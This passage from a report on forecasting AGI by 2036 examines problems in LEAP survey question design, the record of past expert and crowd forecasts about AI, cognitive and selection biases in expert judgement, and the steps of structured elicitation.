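A probability of AGI by 2036 between 15% and 70% is well above zero, and a change of format could not make it 750,000 times smaller without turning a serious possibility into a negligible one. The problem matters more for interpreting the answers of researchers who gave FAOL a 0% chance within ten years. Some may have meant one in 300 and others one in a million, but the survey recorded both as 0%.

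### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first wave, in 2025, included a question about the general pace of AI progress. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the state of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-worthy novels, outcompete any software engineer and develop new cancer cures on its own.

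Panelists then predicted what percentage of LEAP members would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these figures as probabilities, which made it look as though the experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* used the 23% figure as part of its contrast between the panel's forecasts and the much faster progress that AI company leaders expect.

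Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One panelist might be certain that progress will be moderate but that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23%, although the first gives rapid progress no chance.

Even a panelist who reasons carefully will usually give an answer that differs from their own probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it does not. The average share they should expect is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15%, or 30%, which is also their best answer under LEAP's squared-error scoring rule. Under an absolute-error rule, their best answer would have been 15%. Few people work this out in the middle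 of a long survey, and at least one respondent later admitted misreading the question.

A separate objection concerned the scenarios. Panelists could not choose "none of these", so "slow" had to cover everything from the progress described to no progress at all. One critic thought the slow scenario already came close to AGI, and that calling it slow would make faster progress seem normal. A coauthor of the paper replied that some people, by contrast, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. When readers interpret a description this differently, two of them may give the same answer but have different forecasts in mind.

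The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the first objection and corrected its paper and announcement. In the corrected announcement, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The Institute also agreed to make clear that the question was about the best match among three options. It defended the question itself, arguing that forecasts can be scored by counting the votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that each of the paper's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

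Being able to score the forecasts is a good reason to include such a question, but the correction cannot recover what panelists believed. Nobody knows how many predicted a share of votes and how many gave their own probability of rapid progress. Asking for both would have been safer.

LEAP's later AGI question, which asks whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, avoids the worst of this. A majority either agrees or does not, so the answer is a genuine probability. It is still the probability of a verdict, and it relates to the probability of AGI as follows:

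P(panel agrees) = P(AGI) × P(agrees if AGI exists) + P(no AGI) × P(agrees if it does not)

This formula can turn the 15% estimate for a LEAP majority by the end of 2036 into a rough estimate for AGI itself. If there is an 80% chance that a majority would recognize AGI in time and a 2% chance that a majority would wrongly declare it, the probability of AGI is about 17%. Lowering the chance of recognition to 60% raises that to about 22%. These inputs are guesses, but the results suggest that asking about the panel's verdict instead of AGI itself explains only a small part of the gap between LEAP's 15% and the AI safety leaders' 70%.

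### Writing a better ten-year question

A usable question about AGI needs a checkable date and threshold. "Will AI match human experts by the 2030s?" has neither. LEAP's definition is a reasonable starting point, since it states how many tasks AI must do, how well, and at what cost. The question should also specify who will decide the outcome, when, and on what evidence, so that forecasters do not each imagine a different verdict.

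Capability and deployment need separate questions. LEAP requires a commercially available system, which excludes any AI that a company keeps for its own use, however capable. A question about what AI can do in principle avoids that problem but is harder to settle, because judges may have no access to an unreleased system. Forecasters could give one probability that such a system exists by the end of 2036 and another that customers can buy it by then. The difference would show how much of the expected delay comes from companies and regulators.

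All respondents should also get the same assumptions and the same preceding questions. If some of them have to assume that no war or ban interrupts research, their answers are conditional, and respondents should also estimate how likely that condition is.

The survey should use at least two formats. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, could give the probability of AGI by 31 December 2036. The other half could give the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, with "never" as a permitted answer. Anyone who answers 0% or 1% could then restate it as "1 in X". If the formats imply 10% and 24%, as they roughly did for high-level machine intelligence in 2023, the published result should include both, since an average of 17% would hide how much the answer depended on the wording.

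## How accurate have expert forecasts about AI been?

Experts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Some of the field's founders expected machines to match people by the 1980s, while most forecasters since 2022 have expected slower progress than occurred. Because AGI has not arrived, the only AGI forecasts that have failed so far are those that predicted it too early. Forecasts of lesser milestones are more informative because they can prove either too early or too late.

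### Early predictions of human-level AI

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation.

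People still repeat these predictions because they failed so badly, but many of the founders' colleagues were more cautious. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Most answered 20 years, 50 years or more than 50 years. The 20-year forecast was badly wrong, but the 50-year forecast pointed to 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

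In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years away when the prediction was made. Old predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern to recent ones. If people always say that human-level AI is 20 years away, they will eventually be right, but nobody can tell from the prediction when that will be.

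Another finding that many people cite from the paper, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later noticed that the dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a spreadsheet column that described how each person reached their prediction.

Surveys have a better record than famous individuals, though a short one. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2022. The combined forecast from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI gave it a 10% chance within nine years. It did not arrive by either date, which is almost no evidence against a forecast of 10%.

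The 2016 respondents did fairly well on smaller milestones. They gave even odds that AI would outperform people at translation by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. Language models could arguably do both by 2023, so those dates were one to three years too late.

### Tetlock's political experts

Researchers know much more about the accuracy of political experts. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this disagreement made it unclear what "expert" meant. Tetlock spent about two decades collecting some 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

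Most of the questions had three possible answers. For example, a country's growth could rise, fall or stay about the same. Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary forecaster who always gave each answer a one-in-three chance. The average expert did little or no better. Simple rules that extrapolated recent trends did clearly better than the experts.

The experts were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not. Their accuracy fell the further ahead they forecast, and was close to chance at about five years.

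Forecasting whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2036 requires looking twice as far ahead as that. However, technology may be easier to forecast than politics, because computing power and investment tend to follow steadier trends than wars and elections. Tetlock's results are a reason to doubt that expertise alone makes a long-range forecast accurate, but they don't measure how accurate AI experts are.

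### The 2022 tournament

The XPT provides a more direct test. In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, compares the forecasts with the outcomes.

Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. This table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened. The first three rows are benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models.

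| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

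All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who was wrong about one was likely to be wrong about the rest. If we treat them as a single question, the evidence favours the experts by only about three to one. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would raise that to about 65 to one, but this would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology, which helps to explain why they did no better overall. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to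 capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

The experts therefore expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, so this isn't evidence that any one person was too optimistic about everything. But it makes the AI experts' greater accuracy harder to interpret. They may have understood the technology better, or they may, like the climate experts, have been enthusiastic about their own subject and happened to be right.

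Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both algorithms do well on such questions. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation.

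### Short-term accuracy and long-term views

The Forecasting Research Institute also hoped to learn whose long-term views to trust. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others.

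Accuracy and long-term judgement could still be related despite this result. With only 38 resolved questions, many of them about connected events, chance could have hidden a modest correlation. The estimates also concerned risks, and people who agree about when AGI will arrive can disagree about how dangerous it will be.

A more relevant XPT question, which resolves in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

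### Forecasts made since 2024

Forecasters who had seen ChatGPT still underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Between November 2024 and January 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) asked 421 people how well AI would do on several benchmarks by the end of 2025. One was FrontierMath, a set of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score was 2% when the survey opened. Before it closed, OpenAI announced its o3 model, whose score the organizers put at 24%. That was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before the announcement.

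The same respondents forecast programming progress more accurately. They expected that by the end of 2025, AI would come near the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The best models scored about 81% at the end of that year, so progress was, if anything, a little slower than expected.

In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts about the previous 18 months, including those he had made as a member of the LEAP panel. Nearly all of them predicted slower AI progress than actually occurred.

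| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
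| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts predicted faster progress than most of the panel's, so the typical panelist missed by more. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. This matches the XPT results.

The errors were smaller for economic measures than for benchmarks. Scores on FrontierMath reached roughly the level Todd had expected in 2030 more than three years early, while revenue passed the superforecasters' figure about five months early. The share of work assisted by AI was less than two percentage points higher than expected. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

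Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may turn out too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Yet the *AI 2027* team estimates that events overall have moved only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

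These results come from one unusually fast period, and many of them have the same cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Forecasters who assumed it would slow down were wrong about mathematics, programming and time horizons together. Five misses in the table are therefore much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than five misses on unrelated subjects would be.

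### The mathematics forecasts

The largest recorded errors concern unsolved mathematical problems. In December 2024, the median ESPAI respondent expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054, about 29 years later. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, 21 months after that forecast.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge solved a second prize problem in November by proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

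A median date of 2054 is compatible with respondents thinking 2026 was possible. If we assume a constant hazard, a 50% chance by 2054 implies about a 4% chance within the first 21 months. If respondents thought that AI had to pass several other milestones first, their hazard would have risen over time and this early chance would have been lower.

LEAP's experts seem to have done much better. In 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040, which gives a Brier score of 0.16. The lower and upper quartile forecasts, 30% and 81%, give scores of 0.49 and 0.04.

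But a forecast with a deadline 15 years away scores the same whether the event happens in 2026 or 2039. With a constant hazard, a 60% chance over 15 years implies only about a 6% chance in the first year. The 81% forecast implies about 10%, and the 30% forecast about 2%. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most panelists, had given a 7% chance by December 2027. The timing probably surprised most of these forecasters, including those who will score well in 2040.

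At least one person, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, did predict rapid progress of this kind. He made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves some credit, but when enough people make predictions, one of them will usually be right.

When an event given a 4% chance happens, that alone does not prove the forecasters had bad judgement. ESPAI covers dozens of milestones, and people naturally talk about the one that came 28 years early. A fair test would score every milestone whose forecast date has passed, including any that AI has not reached. Still, the mathematics result is hard to dismiss as luck, because forecasts for FrontierMath and the Olympiad were wrong in the same direction.

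A forecaster who badly underestimated AI in mathematics could still be right about how long AGI will take. A computer can check a proof, so AI systems can make many attempts and learn from the ones that work. Most of the jobs an AGI would need to do include decisions that nobody can check so quickly, such as whom to hire or which product to build.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both periods have passed. US regulators have approved hundreds of AI tools for radiology, yet American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025.

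Hinton has since said that he was talking only about reading scans, and that he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. Radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, so better image analysis did not make them unnecessary. His forecast of AI's abilities was much better than his advice to hospitals.

In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road by the end of 2020. Tesla started its first robotaxi service in June 2025, a small one in Austin, Texas, with company employees riding in the cars.

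Forecasts about software have been more accurate. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September this was not true of the software industry as a whole, although Amodei said soon afterwards that it was true of many teams at Anthropic. Todd suggests reading a company leader's forecast of six months as six to 18 months. The same correction would turn ten years into ten to 30, but nobody has tested it over periods that long.

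In all three cases the forecaster was predicting widespread use. Hospitals, regulators and customers had to act before the prediction could come true, whereas a model can reach a new benchmark score as soon as its developer finishes training it. Simon's and Minsky's premature forecasts don't fit this pattern, because they were wrong about what machines would be able to do.

### A million resolved forecasts

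The largest study of forecasting accuracy so far found that crowds are well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. This held across 12 subject areas and over periods from hours to years. A team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University examined about a million resolved questions from Metaculus and three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. *PNAS* published the paper in October 2026, and *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok 2026) quotes its abstract.

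Forecasts were well calibrated long before the answers were known. *The knowability of the future* (2026), which appears to be an earlier version of the *PNAS* paper, describes good calibration even when information was scarce. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), an Israeli news report, says good calibration was already visible after the first quarter of a contract's life. Forecasts became more accurate closer to the event, mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen.

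The study contains almost no direct evidence about questions as long as whether AGI will arrive by 2036, so it does not show that a ten-year forecast is as well calibrated as a ten-day one. A forecast from the first quarter of a four-month question may be made only three months before the deadline. The data cover only ten years, so they could include a ten-year question only if it opened at the very beginning.

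The platforms' good average calibration also hid errors in particular subjects. According to NEWSru.co.il, their probabilities were too high for events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low for elections. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a separate analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket, also found that calibration depends on the subject and the time remaining. Prices in political markets, for example, were often too close to 50%. The paper recommends considering subject and time remaining before treating a market price as a probability.

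The technology result seems to conflict with the XPT, where forecasters' probabilities for AI progress were much too low. The difference may come from the types of question. Many technology questions on these platforms are about whether a company will release a product by a certain date, and products are often late. The answers to questions about benchmark scores depend on the best result from any company, so one company's delay matters less.

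Forecasts on Metaculus, one of the platforms in the study, imply about a 65% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The platforms underestimated AI capabilities, which is a reason to raise that figure. They overestimated technology in general, but that record is less relevant. Neither record includes many questions that ran for a decade.

### Using this record for AGI by 2036

Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field doesn't have enough resolved forecasts to measure its calibration. We can still use the existing record to see how much an error of ordinary size would matter. If AI progresses one and a half times as fast as the LEAP panel expected in spring 2026, then by the end of 2036, about ten and a half years after the survey, it will have made the progress the panel expected to take about 16 years. The table applies this to the Weibull curve behind the panel's 15% estimate.

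| Pace of progress compared with the panel's expectations | Probability of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| Two thirds as fast | 8% |
| As expected | 15% |
| One and a half times as fast | 25% |
| Twice as fast | 34% |

Recent forecasts of benchmark results were often off by more than a factor of two, but there are good reasons not to apply a factor that large to AGI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their maximum scores within two years of release, and that test questions can leak into training data. A model may therefore improve faster on a benchmark than at the work the benchmark is supposed to represent.

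LEAP's forecast also depends on its requirement that AGI be commercially available. Recent errors about capability suggest that AI might be able to do the work sooner than the panel expects, but the radiology and robotaxi forecasts suggest that selling AI for every non-physical occupation could take longer. The recent errors deserve more weight if the question is only about what AI can do.

Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes. Todd says he had corrected his main errors by the end of 2025 and his later forecasts were more accurate. LEAP's panelists gave their AGI dates in April and May 2026, after the XPT results were public and AI had exceeded several of their own early forecasts. If they had already moved their dates earlier in response, raising their 15% because of the same misses would count that evidence twice.

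## Which biases affect expert judgement, and what reduces them?

Few people have all the knowledge needed to forecast AGI. Machine-learning researchers know what current methods can do. Economists know more about what a technology costs to run and how quickly firms adopt it, and skilled forecasters know how to turn incomplete evidence into a probability. LEAP's question about AGI requires all of this knowledge because it covers a system's cost and commercial availability as well as its abilities.

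Grace and colleagues accept that the AI experts they surveyed have no known skill at forecasting. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) goes further, objecting to treating AI researchers as if they had "privileged access" to knowledge about the future. It cites sociological research suggesting that the people closest to a technology are usually less certain about it than people one step removed.

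AI researchers may do better on questions closer to their work. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That answer draws directly on what researchers know, but it gives no date, and AI has improved a great deal since the survey.

Specialist knowledge can help with long-range forecasts, but not on every subject. In 2023 Philip Tetlock and colleagues published scores for forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. One possible reason is that a weapons programme takes years and leaves signs that specialists can recognise, whereas borders often move after a sudden collapse. AI involves both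 gradual and sudden change, since data centres take years to build but a new method can appear without warning.

### Choosing between experts

A planner who can't judge the technical arguments still has to decide which experts to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, what qualified judges think of them, their interests, and their track records.

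A layperson may not be able to check an expert's argument but can often see whether the expert has answered the other side's best points. For example, an expert who expects AGI by 2033 should be able to explain why AI has spread so slowly in radiology, and one who expects it in 2057 why progress in mathematics won't carry over to other work.

Goldman warns that agreement counts only if the experts reached their views at least partly independently. If ten people would repeat whatever their teacher said, their agreement adds nothing to the teacher's opinion.

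Reputation is also a weak guide to accuracy. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues asked scientists to predict how well they and their peers would answer test questions. The scientists largely agreed about who was best, but their rankings were poor predictors of who did well.

Track records are the easiest evidence for an outsider to check, since anyone can see whether an eclipse came when an astronomer said it would. But experts who forecast AGI have track records only on other questions. None of Goldman's tests identifies one profession to trust, so a panel should include researchers, economists and forecasters, and publish each group's answers separately.

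### Ranges that are too narrow

People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, probably because they start from their best guess and think of too few ways it could be wrong. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

The same bias appears in forecasts of technology. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies with the actual costs in 2019. The experts' ranges contained the true cost much less often than ranges from simple statistical models did.

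The effect of widening a forecaster's range on their ten-year estimate depends on their median date. This table shows two forecasters' estimates before and after doubling the width of their ranges. It assumes a lognormal curve, so the event is as likely to take less than half the median time as it is to take more than twice the median time.

| Even-odds date | Original 80% range | AGI by the end of 2036 | Widened 80% range | AGI by the end of 2036 |
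|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2046 | 12 to 33 years | 4% | 7 to 56 years | 19% |
| End of 2033 | 4 to 12 years | 81% | 3 to 19 years | 67% |

Overconfidence makes low probabilities too low and high ones too high. If both groups in a dispute are overconfident, correcting for it brings their probabilities closer together without changing either group's median date.

Interviewers can reduce overconfidence by changing how they ask for a range. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) asked health experts and ecologists for a realistic low value, a high value and a best guess, and then asked how confident they were that the range contained the truth. After the researchers rescaled the ranges to 80% confidence, 68% contained the right answer. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier studies.

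Experts may also give wider ranges if they hear about matters outside their field. Tamara Savage and colleagues (2021) briefed some forecasters on the policy, economic and social factors that could affect a technology, and those forecasters gave wider ranges than the ones who had no briefing.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen, even when that number should not affect the estimate. In a 1987 experiment, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents tour a house and estimate its value. The agents gave higher values when the researchers had shown them a higher asking price, although few said they had relied on it.

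Anchoring pulls a forecast of AGI towards the last date the expert saw. Invitations to the 2023 ESPAI linked to earlier waves of the survey, and anyone who followed the link could have found the previous estimate of about 2060 for HLMI, which would have pulled their answer later. Having just read a company leader's prediction of 2028 would pull an expert's answer earlier. The numbers in a survey's questions may also act as anchors.

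The simplest way to reduce anchoring is to collect experts' estimates before showing them anyone else's. Asking for the low and high values first also helps keep the best guess from anchoring the range. Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues found in 2000 that car experts were less affected by a suggested price if they first had to think of reasons why it might be wrong. An interviewer could similarly ask an expert who expects AGI in 2033 to describe a world in which it has still not arrived by 2050.

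### Who enters the field and who answers

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so a survey of AGI specialists may give early dates even if each of them reasons well. In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached conference attendees at random and received complete answers from 119 people at two general AI conferences and 45 at a conference on human-level AI (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). The attendees at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates and narrower ranges, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for job, region and gender.

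Older surveys show the same pattern. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that people from AGI conferences gave the earliest dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey and supplied more than 40% of its responses. The survey's overall median therefore depended partly on whom the organizers had invited.

Non-experts can give earlier dates than experts, however. In a survey by Toby Walsh, two groups of AI and robotics experts gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for human-level AI, while non-experts gave a median of 2039. The non-experts were also self-selected, because Walsh recruited them through an online article about an AI that beat professional poker players.

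Organizers can reduce this bias by inviting everyone on a list made for another purpose, such as a general AI conference's list of authors. ESPAI does this, but only 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 took part.

AI Impacts tried to keep opinions about AI from affecting who answered its survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward. AI Impacts then tested for participation bias by looking up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Some groups were less likely to respond than the average researcher.

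| Group | Likelihood of responding, compared with average |
|---|---|
| Working in industry | 61% |
| Women | 66% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% |
| In Asia | 84% |

Most of these differences should have little effect on the dates. Highly cited researchers gave similar HLMI dates to everyone else, and women were only about a tenth of both samples. Asia is the exception, because respondents who took their first degree there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. But even if half the invited researchers were from Asia, correcting for their lower response rate would move the average date earlier by less than a year.

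The test compared people's jobs and backgrounds, so it could not show whether sceptics within each group were less likely to reply. Katja Grace's 2025 *FAQ* on AI Impacts' methods gives some evidence against this bias. About 95% of people who answered one question in 2023 reached the end, so few quit because they disliked the questions. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, which suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey.

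Grace also mentions a tiny informal poll in which about 10% of non-respondents seemed to have declined because of their opinions. If all of them would have given HLMI no chance within ten years, and the other non-respondents would have answered like participants, the average ten-year probability would fall only from 18.3% to 16.7%. But if non-respondents overall would have averaged 10%, the true figure would be about 11%. The test can't rule that out, although the low drop-out rate makes it less likely.

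*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, also found no worrying differences between respondents and non-respondents. For example, 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents were men. This result has the same limitation, because two groups with similar shares of men can still hold different views about AGI.

### Do people predict AGI within their own lifetimes?

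Sceptics sometimes say that people predict that AGI will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. The writer Kevin Kelly named this idea the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after two people who had noticed the pattern in technology predictions. If it were true, a 65-year-old would tend to give an earlier date than a 30-year-old.

Armstrong and Sotala compared the dates in their collection of AI predictions with each predictor's life expectancy and found no sign that people tend to place the event near the end of their own lives. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI provides weaker evidence against this bias. The number of years researchers had spent in the field had no significant effect on their dates for high-level machine intelligence, but years in the field are only a rough guide to age, and half of the respondents had worked in their area for five years or less.

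The theory that experts predict AGI within their own lifetimes because they hope to see it fits only one of these two dates from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Most respondents can expect to be alive in 2047, their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the group asked about occupations gave a combined date of 2116, when nearly all of them will be dead. A forecaster's hope of seeing AGI is not a good enough reason to move their forecast later.

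### Money and reputation

Experts may adjust their public forecasts towards whatever helps their career or employer. AI companies gain from predictions that AGI is near, and so can a charity that works to prevent its dangers, because such predictions help attract donations. An academic may prefer a later date because a failed prediction of imminent AGI would be embarrassing. A professional critic of AI would lose an audience by agreeing with the enthusiasts.

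David Laster and colleagues found in 1999 that economic forecasters at independent firms, whose pay probably depended most on publicity, made the forecasts furthest from the consensus. Tetlock found that the political experts whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Journalists therefore tend to report forecasts from people with a reason to make bold ones.

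There is less evidence that incentives distort AGI forecasts. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic about recent progress, but most other people were too pessimistic. Industry staff on the LEAP panel gave forecasts similar to those of economists, perhaps because they were answering a research survey and not trying to impress investors.

The people who run surveys also have interests. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize ESPAI partly because AI Impacts, which runs it, is concerned with existential risk. AI Impacts replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, and that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, to reduce bias in who responds. Readers can check some of this because AI Impacts publishes its questions and anonymous data.

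Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose future they predict. Survey organizers can also keep answers anonymous, publish respondents' financial interests by group, and reward accuracy on questions that resolve soon. None of these measures gives anyone a strong incentive to be accurate about 2036, because the reward would come ten years after the forecast.

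### Experts who read each other

AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same well-known people speak, so a hundred of their forecasts may contain much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. Copying pulls forecasts towards the currently popular date, which may be too early or too late, and makes the group look more certain than it should.

In a 2011 study, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich the same factual questions several times. Some students could see other people's answers between attempts. Those students' answers became more alike, but the group did not become more accurate.

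The dates AI researchers gave in ESPAI vary very widely, which suggests that they have not all copied one view. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, only 10% said "a lot". Many apparently believe in a consensus that does not exist. If researchers start to treat a published median as that consensus, later surveys could show more agreement without any new evidence.

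Private first estimates help here too, but they cannot undo copying that happened before the survey. An interviewer can ask experts which evidence changed their minds and where they found it. If 30 experts cite the same graph, an analyst should treat the graph as one piece of evidence that 30 people found convincing.

### Straight lines and exponential trends

People tend to extend an exponential trend as if it were closer to a straight line. A quantity that doubles every year grows to 1,024 times its original size in ten years, while a straight-line projection from the first year's increase gives only 11 times.

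In 1975, William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of numbers that grew exponentially and asked them to continue it. Often, two thirds of the participants gave answers below 10% of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth did not help, and neither did everyday experience of growing quantities.

The tendency to project growth in a straight line makes a ten-year estimate too low. It may partly explain why most forecasters have underestimated AI since 2022, but they could also have understood the trend and expected it to slow. The energy experts whom Meng and colleagues studied underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, and so did the statistical models, which did not assume linear growth.

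Calculating the trend instead of judging it by eye reduces this bias. An interviewer can first ask how long the trend will continue, then calculate the level it would reach by then, and ask whether that would be enough for AGI. Asking these questions separately shows whether two experts disagree about the trend or about what AGI requires.

Forecasters who take exponential trends seriously can also overestimate the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

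### How structured elicitation works

Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting probabilities from experts. Most modern versions combine the remedies above. The steps for estimating the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 would be roughly as follows.

1. **Train the experts with feedback.** They answer practice questions with known answers, giving a range or probability each time, and then see how often they were right.
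2. **Collect private first estimates.** Each expert reads the same definition and background evidence, and answers without seeing anyone else's numbers.
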